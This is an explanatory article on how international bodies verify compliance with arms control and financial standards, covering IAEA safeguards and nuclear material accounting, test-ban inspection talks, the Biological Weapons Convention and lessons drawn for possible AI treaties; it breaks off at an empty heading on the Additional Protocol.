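# International institutions for verifying compliance with global technology norms

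## How international bodies check compliance with shared rules

States that agree to limit a dangerous technology, or a financial risk they share, need a way to check whether the others are keeping the agreement. Since the Second World War, governments have set up permanent organisations with their own inspectors, joint commissions of two rival powers, and committees of officials who review one another's rules. Verification is the gathering and weighing of evidence about compliance, which is conduct that meets the agreed rule.

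In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy to propose inspections and other means "to protect complying States against the hazards of violations and evasions". *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the commission's members were still debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure in 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power and the commission ceased to function. Today's verification bodies each took on a narrower task.

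Artificial intelligence has renewed debate about these bodies. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) noted that the initials of nuclear and financial watchdogs had begun to appear in AI policy talks the year before. These watchdogs attract interest because they have long experience with the problem of checking compliance. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that this problem might make AI treaties infeasible, since states could agree on limits and still have no way to check them.

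### Why a state may cheat on a limit it wants

Suppose two rival states agree to stop building a new weapon, and each would rather neither had it than both did. We can illustrate their incentives with invented scores. If both keep the agreement, each scores 3. If both cheat, they pay for an arms race and each scores 1. If only one cheats, it gains a military edge and scores 4, while the other scores 0.

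If its rival complies, either government gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If its rival cheats, it gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Each government therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

States may also cheat out of fear rather than greed. Suppose a state that cheats alone scores only 2, because the weapon is expensive and gives little advantage. Each state would then gladly comply if it were sure the other would, but a state that complies alone still scores 0. With these scores, complying is the better choice only for a government that thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply. A government that puts the odds at 40 percent will cheat, and its rival, suspecting this, has reason to do the same. This is an assurance game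 with low trust. Baker identifies both patterns as the likely incentives where monitoring is poor, and adds that weak monitoring deters less, gives each side more reason to cheat first, and makes cheating harder to stop.

Inspections can deter cheating even if detection isn't certain. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if inspectors catch a cheater early enough for the other state to start building too, both states score 1 and the cheater loses its 4. If the chance of getting caught is one half, cheating on a rival that complies brings 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 from complying. Any chance above one in three is enough to make cheating the worse choice. Mayhew and colleagues regard complete confidence as unattainable. Negotiators instead aim for what they call sufficient confidence, and how much is sufficient is a political judgement that varies with the stakes and the parties'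 past conduct.

Early warning also protects a state that complies, so that state needs less confidence that its rival will comply too. When inspectors catch half of all cheating, a government with these scores should comply only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. When they catch 80 percent, it should comply if it thinks the chance of its rival complying is better than one in eight. Mayhew and colleagues consider Reagan's "trust but verify" misleading on this point. In their view, parties verify because they do not trust each other, and trust may follow later.

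The example depends on two conditions that are hard to meet in practice. First, someone has to act on what the inspectors find. If a cheater who is caught still gets 3 or more, even perfect detection will not make cheating a worse choice than complying. Second, states have to be willing to accept inspections. Inspectors who can see a violation can often see military or commercial secrets as well, and Baker points out that states will refuse a system that reveals too much or costs too much.

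### The work in five steps

Every international system for checking compliance has to set a rule, collect evidence, judge it, respond to violations, and revise the rule when circumstances change. The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, covers all five steps.

Under the statute, any state that receives the agency's help agrees not to use it for a military purpose. Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material. The state may send officials with them if this causes no delay. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, a body of member states, decides whether the state has failed to comply.

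The Board first calls on the violating state to correct the fault and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the fault within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority. Changing the rules is slow because an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members under their own constitutions. A state that objects to an amendment may leave.

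Technical staff gather the evidence, and governments judge it. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, according to IntelliNews's *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), and Iran rejected the legal basis of the decision.

### Treaty bodies with inspectors

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the General Assembly. Its statute took effect on 29 July 1957, once eighteen states had ratified it, and the IAEA's *List of Member States* showed 180 members in November 2024. North Korea joined in 1974 and withdrew in 1994.

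Under its statute, the agency applies safeguards, its checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, only to its own projects or where states ask for them, so membership alone does not oblige a state to open its nuclear plants. A separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Those states must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors test the declaration. Baker counted ten states that have not committed to forgoing nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises the arsenals of five of them, and the other five belong to no non-proliferation treaty.

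The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its inspectors verify the destruction of stockpiles, visit declared chemical facilities, and can investigate reports of chemical weapons use.

The treaty behind a third body, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), is not yet in force. States finished negotiating it in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and Baker found in 2023 that eight had not. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission runs most of the planned verification system, a network of about 300 stations that detect the sound waves, ground tremors and radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

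Mayhew and colleagues see an advantage in the design of the two younger organisations. Each has authority over its whole treaty, so members and staff can take up any question about how the treaty is working. The IAEA predates the NPT, and its only role under that treaty is verification, so many other disputes have to wait for the parties' review meetings.

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, verified their arms control treaties without an international organisation. Under their first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, each side monitored the other with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. Later treaties added data exchanges and inspections by the other side, and the inspection protocol of the 1991 START I treaty ran to 74 pages. The two governments took doubts about compliance to a joint commission, and no third party could rule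 on their disputes. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, each side accused the other of violations. The commission could not settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

Two-party verification is easier to manage and gives both sides the same rights, but it excludes other states. At a workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that they had to take the great powers' compliance on trust. Verification also ends when the treaty does. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, had expired by April 2026 with nothing to replace it, and Mayhew and colleagues fear that the skills needed to negotiate and run such a system will now fade.

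### Financial networks and soft law

Governments chose a lighter form of cooperation to deal with bank failures, which also cross borders. The Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed amid serious trouble in currency and banking markets. The committee's members are now 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions.

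Governments face a milder version of the temptation in the arms example. A government that lets its banks hold less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) helps them undercut foreign competitors, and part of the damage from a collapse falls on other countries. The Basel Committee therefore agrees on minimum standards, mainly for capital, that apply to all internationally active banks. Under its *Charter*, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, and its members commit to putting the standards into domestic rules by a set date and to undergoing reviews of how well they have done so.

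The Basel Committee's standards are agreed but non-binding, which lawyers call soft law. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a legal chapter, notes that the committee's charter is not a treaty, and that the committee is not an international organisation and has no legal personality. Yet many countries have adopted its standards, including some that have no seat on it.

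The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. Its founding act was one very short paragraph in the declaration of the Group of Seven's Paris summit in July 1989, according to the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*. Governments meant the FATF to be temporary but renewed it several times. Ministers made it open-ended from 2020 in the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), and by then its work also covered the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Members promise to carry out its recommendations in full and to accept peer review, in which officials from other members assess them and the FATF publishes the assessment.

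The FATF lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. Regional bodies modelled on the FATF extend the same reviews to a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, and the FATF publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. In June 2026 it removed Algeria and Namibia from one of these lists after visits to both countries (FATF, 2026).

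Leaders of the Group of Twenty created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, during the global financial crisis, by turning an older forum into a body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 jurisdictions and the European Union, as well as the Basel Committee and other standard setters. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, and the FSB says it works through "moral suasion and peer pressure".

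None of the three has inspectors like the IAEA's. Much of their outside evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a treaty-based organisation best known for lending to governments in financial difficulty. The IMF and the World Bank examine countries' financial sectors under the Financial Sector Assessment Program, and the FSB uses the published reports in its peer reviews. The IMF and the World Bank also assess countries against the FATF's standards.

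### Binding treaties and soft law compared

| Body | What it limits | Legal force | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Binding safeguards agreements | Its own inspectors | Its Board and General Conference; the UN Security Council |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons | Binding treaty | Its own inspectors | Member states jointly; the UN in grave cases |
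| CTBTO | Nuclear test explosions | Treaty not in force | Monitoring stations | Nobody yet |
| US-Russian treaties | Missiles, bombers, deployed warheads | Binding until expiry or withdrawal | Each side | The other side, by withdrawing |
| Basel Committee | Risks taken by banks | None | Officials of other members | Nobody; peer pressure |
| FATF | Money laundering; financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation | Political commitment | Officials of other members; IMF and World Bank | FATF, by public listing or suspension |
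| FSB | Risks to the whole financial system | None | Officials of other members, using IMF and World Bank reports | Nobody; peer pressure |

A treaty mainly adds a right of entry. Foreign inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because the state is legally bound to admit them, and refusing them is a breach that the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can take to the Security Council. Networks of financial regulators do not need this right because national supervisors already have legal power over domestic banks. Once a country writes a Basel standard into law, its banks must follow it. The promise between governments remains informal, so a government that breaks it faces criticism from its peers but no legal claim.

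Informality makes the rules much easier to change. The FATF's members can take on a new task by consensus at a meeting, while well over a hundred states must approve an amendment to the IAEA's statute through their own constitutional procedures. For a fast-changing technology, this flexibility may matter as much as legal force. Informality also suits rules that most members would want to follow anyway, but it is much less reassuring where a single undetected violation could decide a war.

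A legally binding treaty does not guarantee that states will be bound. They can decline to ratify it, as with the test ban, or let it expire, as with New START. The test ban is unusual because governments built most of the means of checking compliance, and have kept them running, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

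## Choosing a rule that other states can check

Negotiators often want to limit something that outsiders cannot see. A nuclear warhead fits in a truck and can sit in any guarded building, so a government cannot count its rival's warheads from a distance. But a missile silo takes a long time to build and shows up in satellite photographs. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited missile launchers as a visible proxy for the warheads that each feared from the other.

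The 1972 agreement capped the number of launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Both sides fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals grew while they stayed under the cap.

A ban on chemical weapons is hard to check because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends as a weapon, but inspectors cannot observe intentions, so their routine work centres on lists of named chemicals. A new poison can fall under the general ban without appearing on any list. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but member states added them to the lists only after an attack with one of them in England in 2018.

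Nuclear safeguards track material because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why tracking material is easier than policing its use in building a weapon. The plants that make the material are large, few and slow. Weapons work is small and quick, could take place at many military bases, and looks much like the testing of ordinary explosives. Inspectors who follow only the material can therefore miss a state that is preparing everything else. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends computing power as a proxy for AI capability for similar reasons, since large training runs need many chips and much electricity.

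### Why access can make a deal harder

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals could in principle save this money by negotiating the same outcome that their arms would have produced. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could open every base and factory to its rival, which would then notice cheating at once and would not need to rely on trust.

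States refuse such access because an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that a deal is possible only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain more from attacking or outbuilding its rival than from keeping the deal.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows where the first requirement comes from. In each period, a secret weapons programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheater than the outcome it would face if caught. Monitors detect an unfinished programme with probability *τ*, and keeping the deal is worth up to *S* more than losing it. The state will comply if

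(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the average gain from cheating for one period. The left side is the average loss, because the state loses *S* if monitors detect the programme or if the programme succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon.

Suppose that *k* is 2, *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 100 and *S* is 20. Cheating then gains 8 on average, and monitors must detect at least a third of unfinished programmes to outweigh that gain. Suppose also that inspections good enough to detect more than half would expose dangerous secrets. Any detection rate between a third and a half satisfies both governments. If a more powerful weapon raises *G* to 150, the minimum rises to 61 percent. No system of inspections will then work, because the minimum is above the safe maximum.

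If satellites and spies already detect enough cheating, states can make a deal without inspections. If not, they can still make one if some form of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough. Otherwise, they make no deal. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections gave away no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because states could then allow perfect detection and the victim of cheating could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement.

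The risk to a state of admitting inspectors depends on what else is at the site and how much its rivals already know. Inspections of civilian plants in a country with a free press reveal little that is new to rivals, while inspections of weapons factories in a secretive state may reveal a great deal. A neutral inspectorate could reduce the risk by reporting only whether the state complied, but the state would have to trust that its rivals had not infiltrated the inspectorate.

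### Evidence from three arms races

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the obstructed visits involved presidential palaces or the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

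Between the world wars, the great powers limited the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships without inspections. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship from one source or another long before it was finished. The same governments failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have watched the factories closely enough. Britain opposed inspections because they could reveal that some of its stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". France might then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

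A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. A proposal to freeze missile and bomber numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to an agreement in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers from space. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The United States and the Soviet Union settled for narrower inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty.

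The naval treaties are the best evidence for the theory, because the same governments, in the same period, limited the weapons they could watch from outside and failed to limit the others. The evidence from Iraq is less clear. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq had disarmed, and there would have been no war. This assumes that the US government cared more about disarming Iraq than about replacing its government, which it was also trying to do at the time.

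In the INF case, the trade-off eased partly because Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The danger of inspections is thus partly a matter of political opinion, so it is hard to measure separately from a government's wish for a deal. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, but other causes may explain much of the spending.

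Other scholars look first at what governments want. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states negotiate for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) first asks why adversaries would negotiate at all, then how they could enforce a deal.

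Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* has since added a political explanation. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when upheaval inside a country makes its intentions uncertain. A government that was sure its rival would cheat now sees some chance of cooperation, and will try an agreement if monitoring is strong. The INF Treaty fits this account too, since Gorbachev was new to power and Reagan was losing support at home. The trade-off seems to explain which weapons an agreement covers, and whether it allows inspectors, better than it explains when rivals are ready to sign.

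### Three inspections or seven

Governments can make a deal easier to reach by accepting more doubt about compliance. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. According to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), the United States first insisted on between twelve and twenty visits a year, then suggested eight to ten. By April 1963 it was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

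William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events in the Soviet Union each year, and thought other intelligence might rule out as many as half. The CIA's director, John McCone, recorded this in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Suppose 25 suspicious events remain, inspectors choose which to visit at random, and a visit to a test site always finds proof. If one event is a test, seven inspections have a 28 percent chance of finding it and three have a 12 percent chance. If four are tests, seven inspections have a 76 percent chance of finding at least one and three have a 42 percent chance.

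More inspections are always better on this measure, but no number of them removes all doubt. Very small tests would have escaped detection anyway. Foster put the limit at one kiloton in granite and ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. He believed the Soviet Union might hide a few tests but not a useful series, and would personally have accepted six inspections when official policy was ten. McCone, who had heard the same estimates, worried that the treaty would stop American progress without guaranteeing that Soviet work would stop too. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

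Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy offered precautions against spying by inspectors travelling to a site. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and a misunderstanding about their number made agreement harder. After informal conversations without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that the Americans would accept two to four visits, while the American negotiator remembered offering eight to ten.

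In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The three governments then agreed, again, on a rule they could monitor from outside, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal.

Opponents of a wider ban kept using the remaining doubt to argue against it. Daley, citing Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives the example of a state that muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters of the ban stressed the difficulty and the risks to a cheater.

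### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors and no organisation to employ them. There is no good proxy for biological weapons production that other states could check. As Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building that houses it may hold valuable trade secrets.

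The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, using a civilian biotechnology organisation as cover for much of it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other members of the convention had no right to inspect the plant. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union held a veto there. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

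In the 1990s members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention. The talks stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would put trade secrets and defensive research at risk without making cheating much easier to detect. By that reasoning, the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. Members also disagreed about export controls.

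Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group that decides by consensus. By late August 2026, its delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreed paragraphs are not binding until members accept the whole text. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the work in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. The group's mandate ends after its last session, due on 7–11 December 2026.

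Even if delegates fully agreed on the draft, it would not create inspections, only another working group to discuss possible verification measures. In August, delegates were still arguing about whether those measures could be binding. Two new mechanisms would come sooner, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding".

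CBW Events nevertheless gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared. A ban can discourage governments that would rather not break their word, even if nobody checks. But states may also have had military reasons to avoid these weapons, and without inspections outsiders cannot be sure how many secret programmes there have been.

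### Scoring how closely treaties verify

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested whether governments match verification to danger. If they did, a ban on biological weapons would be among the most closely checked agreements. During a two-day research event in April 2026, the team scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means have lower weights.

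| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet strategic weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian strategic weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
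| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, though there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry as well as danger, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks from each other. Treaties with many members had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. Comparing the two averages therefore cannot separate the effect of danger from the effect of having only two parties.

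The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose by hand, and their online tool lets users adjust the weights and see how the rankings change. Some results look odd however one interprets the scores. For example, the Antarctic Treaty scores below a convention with no inspectors, even though it gives members' observers free access to every part of the continent at any time.

The index scores a treaty's provisions, so a high score does not show how much cheating they would catch or whether the treaty will last. The INF Treaty collapsed, New START expired, and the United States withdrew from the Iran deal. A low score does not mean that verification was inadequate either, since the interwar naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for over a decade without inspections. The index also covers only agreements that states concluded, so it cannot show how often the demand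 for strict verification prevented one. It omits, for example, the comprehensive test ban that failed in 1963.

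## Declarations and the accounting of nuclear material

The IAEA can partly calculate how much nuclear cheating its inspectors would catch, because they can count and weigh plutonium and uranium and know roughly how much it takes to make a bomb. The calculation covers only material that a state has declared. To find undeclared material, the agency needs other methods, many of which it developed after failing to detect undeclared nuclear work in Iraq.

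### What a state declares

States accept the NPT's safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires them to keep national accounts of their nuclear material. Plant operators measure and record what they hold, and a national authority collects their records and reports to the IAEA.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, full accounting begins when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, not at the mine. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that its agreement permits, such as powering submarines, but it must first make an arrangement with the agency.

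A state has to send the agency preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas. Each is a zone, such as a storage hall or a production line, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. If one step of the process involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a separate area around that step. Inspectors can then account for the material going in and out without studying the step.

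Operators record every movement of material and periodically take a physical inventory. The state sends the agency the results in a physical inventory listing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the listing as a complete, itemised list of the material's type, quantity, location and form, such as pellets, powder or gas.

When material moves between two areas or two countries, the sender and the receiver both report it. The agency matches the two reports and sends states the results twice a year. A state that invents a shipment to cover a loss therefore needs a matching false receipt, perhaps from a foreign government.

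### How much material matters

The agency measures losses against a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. The amount allows for material lost during manufacturing, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon.

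| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

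These times assume the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested the plants it needs and has made the other parts of the bomb. The agency uses them in its standard inspection criteria to set how quickly inspectors should notice a loss. A yearly check would be too slow for a store of plutonium oxide, since the material could be in a weapon long before the inspectors came back.

### The balance equation

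At the end of each accounting period, the operator closes the books on a material balance area with one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Receipts here include every increase, such as plutonium that forms in a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as measured waste. Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. According to the records, 520 kg should remain. If the operator finds 515 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for.

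At a power reactor, the recorded amount of nuclear material minus the amount found should be zero, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. Any other result points to a problem, though it may be only a clerical mistake. Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases rarely get zero, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. The result can be negative, which means the operator has found more material than the books show.

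In the 1970s the agency used operating experience to set the measurement error it expects at each type of facility. The expected error is 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a reprocessing plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 percent at a separate waste store, because waste is hard to measure.

At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 1 percent is a standard deviation, so the balance would be off by more than 80 kg in about one year in three even if no plutonium had been diverted.

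Suppose the agency investigates whenever the apparent loss is more than twice the standard deviation, or 160 kg. A plant from which nothing was taken would set off a false alarm in about 2.3 percent of years. If someone had taken 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise only to 2.9 percent. It would reach 50 percent only if someone had taken 160 kg. The agency could lower the threshold, but it would then have to investigate many more false alarms. The glossary gives 1 percent as a typical false alarm rate, which would require a threshold of about 186 kg.

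Closing the books more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. In a month the same plant handles about 667 kg, and 1 percent of that is less than 7 kg. If 8 kg disappeared in a single month, the chance of an alarm under the same rule would be about 21 percent. But with twelve tests a year, there would also be a 24 percent chance of at least one false alarm at a plant where nothing was stolen. These calculations leave out the material still inside pipes and tanks, which the operator often has to estimate while the plant is running.

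Monthly accounts are less useful against someone who takes a little at a time. If errors were independent from month to month, they would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation for the year would fall from 80 kg to about 23 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. But a badly calibrated instrument produces the same error every month, which repeated measurement does not remove. So at the largest plants, the balance equation alone cannot rule out that someone has taken enough plutonium for a bomb.

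### Checking a sample

The balance also depends on the operator's own figures. A cheater could empty a container and still record it as full. The books would balance, and only measuring the container would reveal the loss. Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they measure a random sample.

The agency calculates how many to choose with the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

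*N* is the number of containers, *b* is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and *d* is the number of containers that must be missing or empty to add up to a significant quantity. If inspectors check *n* of the containers, each empty one has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of being missed. The chance that all *d* are missed is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

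Suppose a store has 100 containers, each said to hold 2 kg of plutonium. A cheater who wants 8 kg has to empty four. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft, inspectors must check 53 containers. For a 50 percent chance, they need to check only 16. The higher chance requires more than three times the work, which is why the agency does not demand the same certainty everywhere.

A theft spread over more containers is easier to find by this method. If the cheater takes half the plutonium from each of eight containers, inspectors need to check only 32 containers to have a 95 percent chance of picking one of the eight, but their instruments must be able to tell a half-full container from a full one. A cheater could also take 80 grams from every container in the store. Every container sampled would then be short, but only by 4 percent, which a quick test could miss.

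Inspectors use different methods on different items selected for inspection. They can use portable radiation detectors to find containers that are empty or hold the wrong material. To find small losses, they weigh containers and take samples for chemical analysis at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, or at approved laboratories in member states. Spent fuel in a storage pool gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can view from above the water to distinguish real fuel from dummies.

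Inspectors can also recalculate the material balance using their own measurements instead of the operator's. This is useful against a cheater who hides part of a theft in false records and part in measurement error. A cheater can also exaggerate the plutonium lost in waste until the balance looks normal, so inspectors have to check claimed losses as well as stocks.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material repeatedly. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they can seal it and check on later visits whether anyone has broken the seal. A camera can show whether anyone moved the container between visits. Some reactors run for 18 months without refuelling. The core stays under seal during that time, and inspectors check the fuel when the operator next opens the reactor. If inspectors were wrong about what was in a container when they sealed it, checking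 the seal will not reveal the error.

### Why accurate accounts may be incomplete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Accounting is a good way to test whether a declaration is correct. But if a state has a second store that it never declared, inspectors could measure all 100 containers in the first store and still find nothing wrong.

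Iraq had such a gap in its declarations. It had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme. Mayhew and colleagues explain that safeguards had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. This was partly a matter of practice, since a comprehensive agreement covers undeclared material too. But inspectors had little information about what else to look for and little access to other places.

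In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea stated that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Samples that inspectors took at the plant gave more than one separation date, which suggested that it had done so several times. Inspectors could estimate the dates because some of the plutonium in spent fuel decays into another element, americium, at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified.

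The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had left out. Waste from reprocessing might have helped to establish the amount, so the agency requested a special inspection of two sites where it suspected that North Korea had stored some. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes special inspections as an option for cases where a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused the inspection, and years later it left the NPT.

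In North Korea, the hidden activity had involved a declared plant and left traces there, so carefully checking whether the declaration was correct also cast doubt on whether it was complete. Iraq, however, had kept much of its programme separate from its declared material, so better accounting of that material would have done little to expose the programme.

A state can also ask inspectors to confirm that its declaration is complete. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, it granted the IAEA access "any time, anywhere". Mayhew and colleagues report that this access allowed the agency to reconstruct past nuclear work and verify that South Africa had identified all its weapons activities and stopped them. South Africa wanted to be believed, so its case is little evidence of how well inspections would work against a government that resisted them.

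### What the Additional Protocol added

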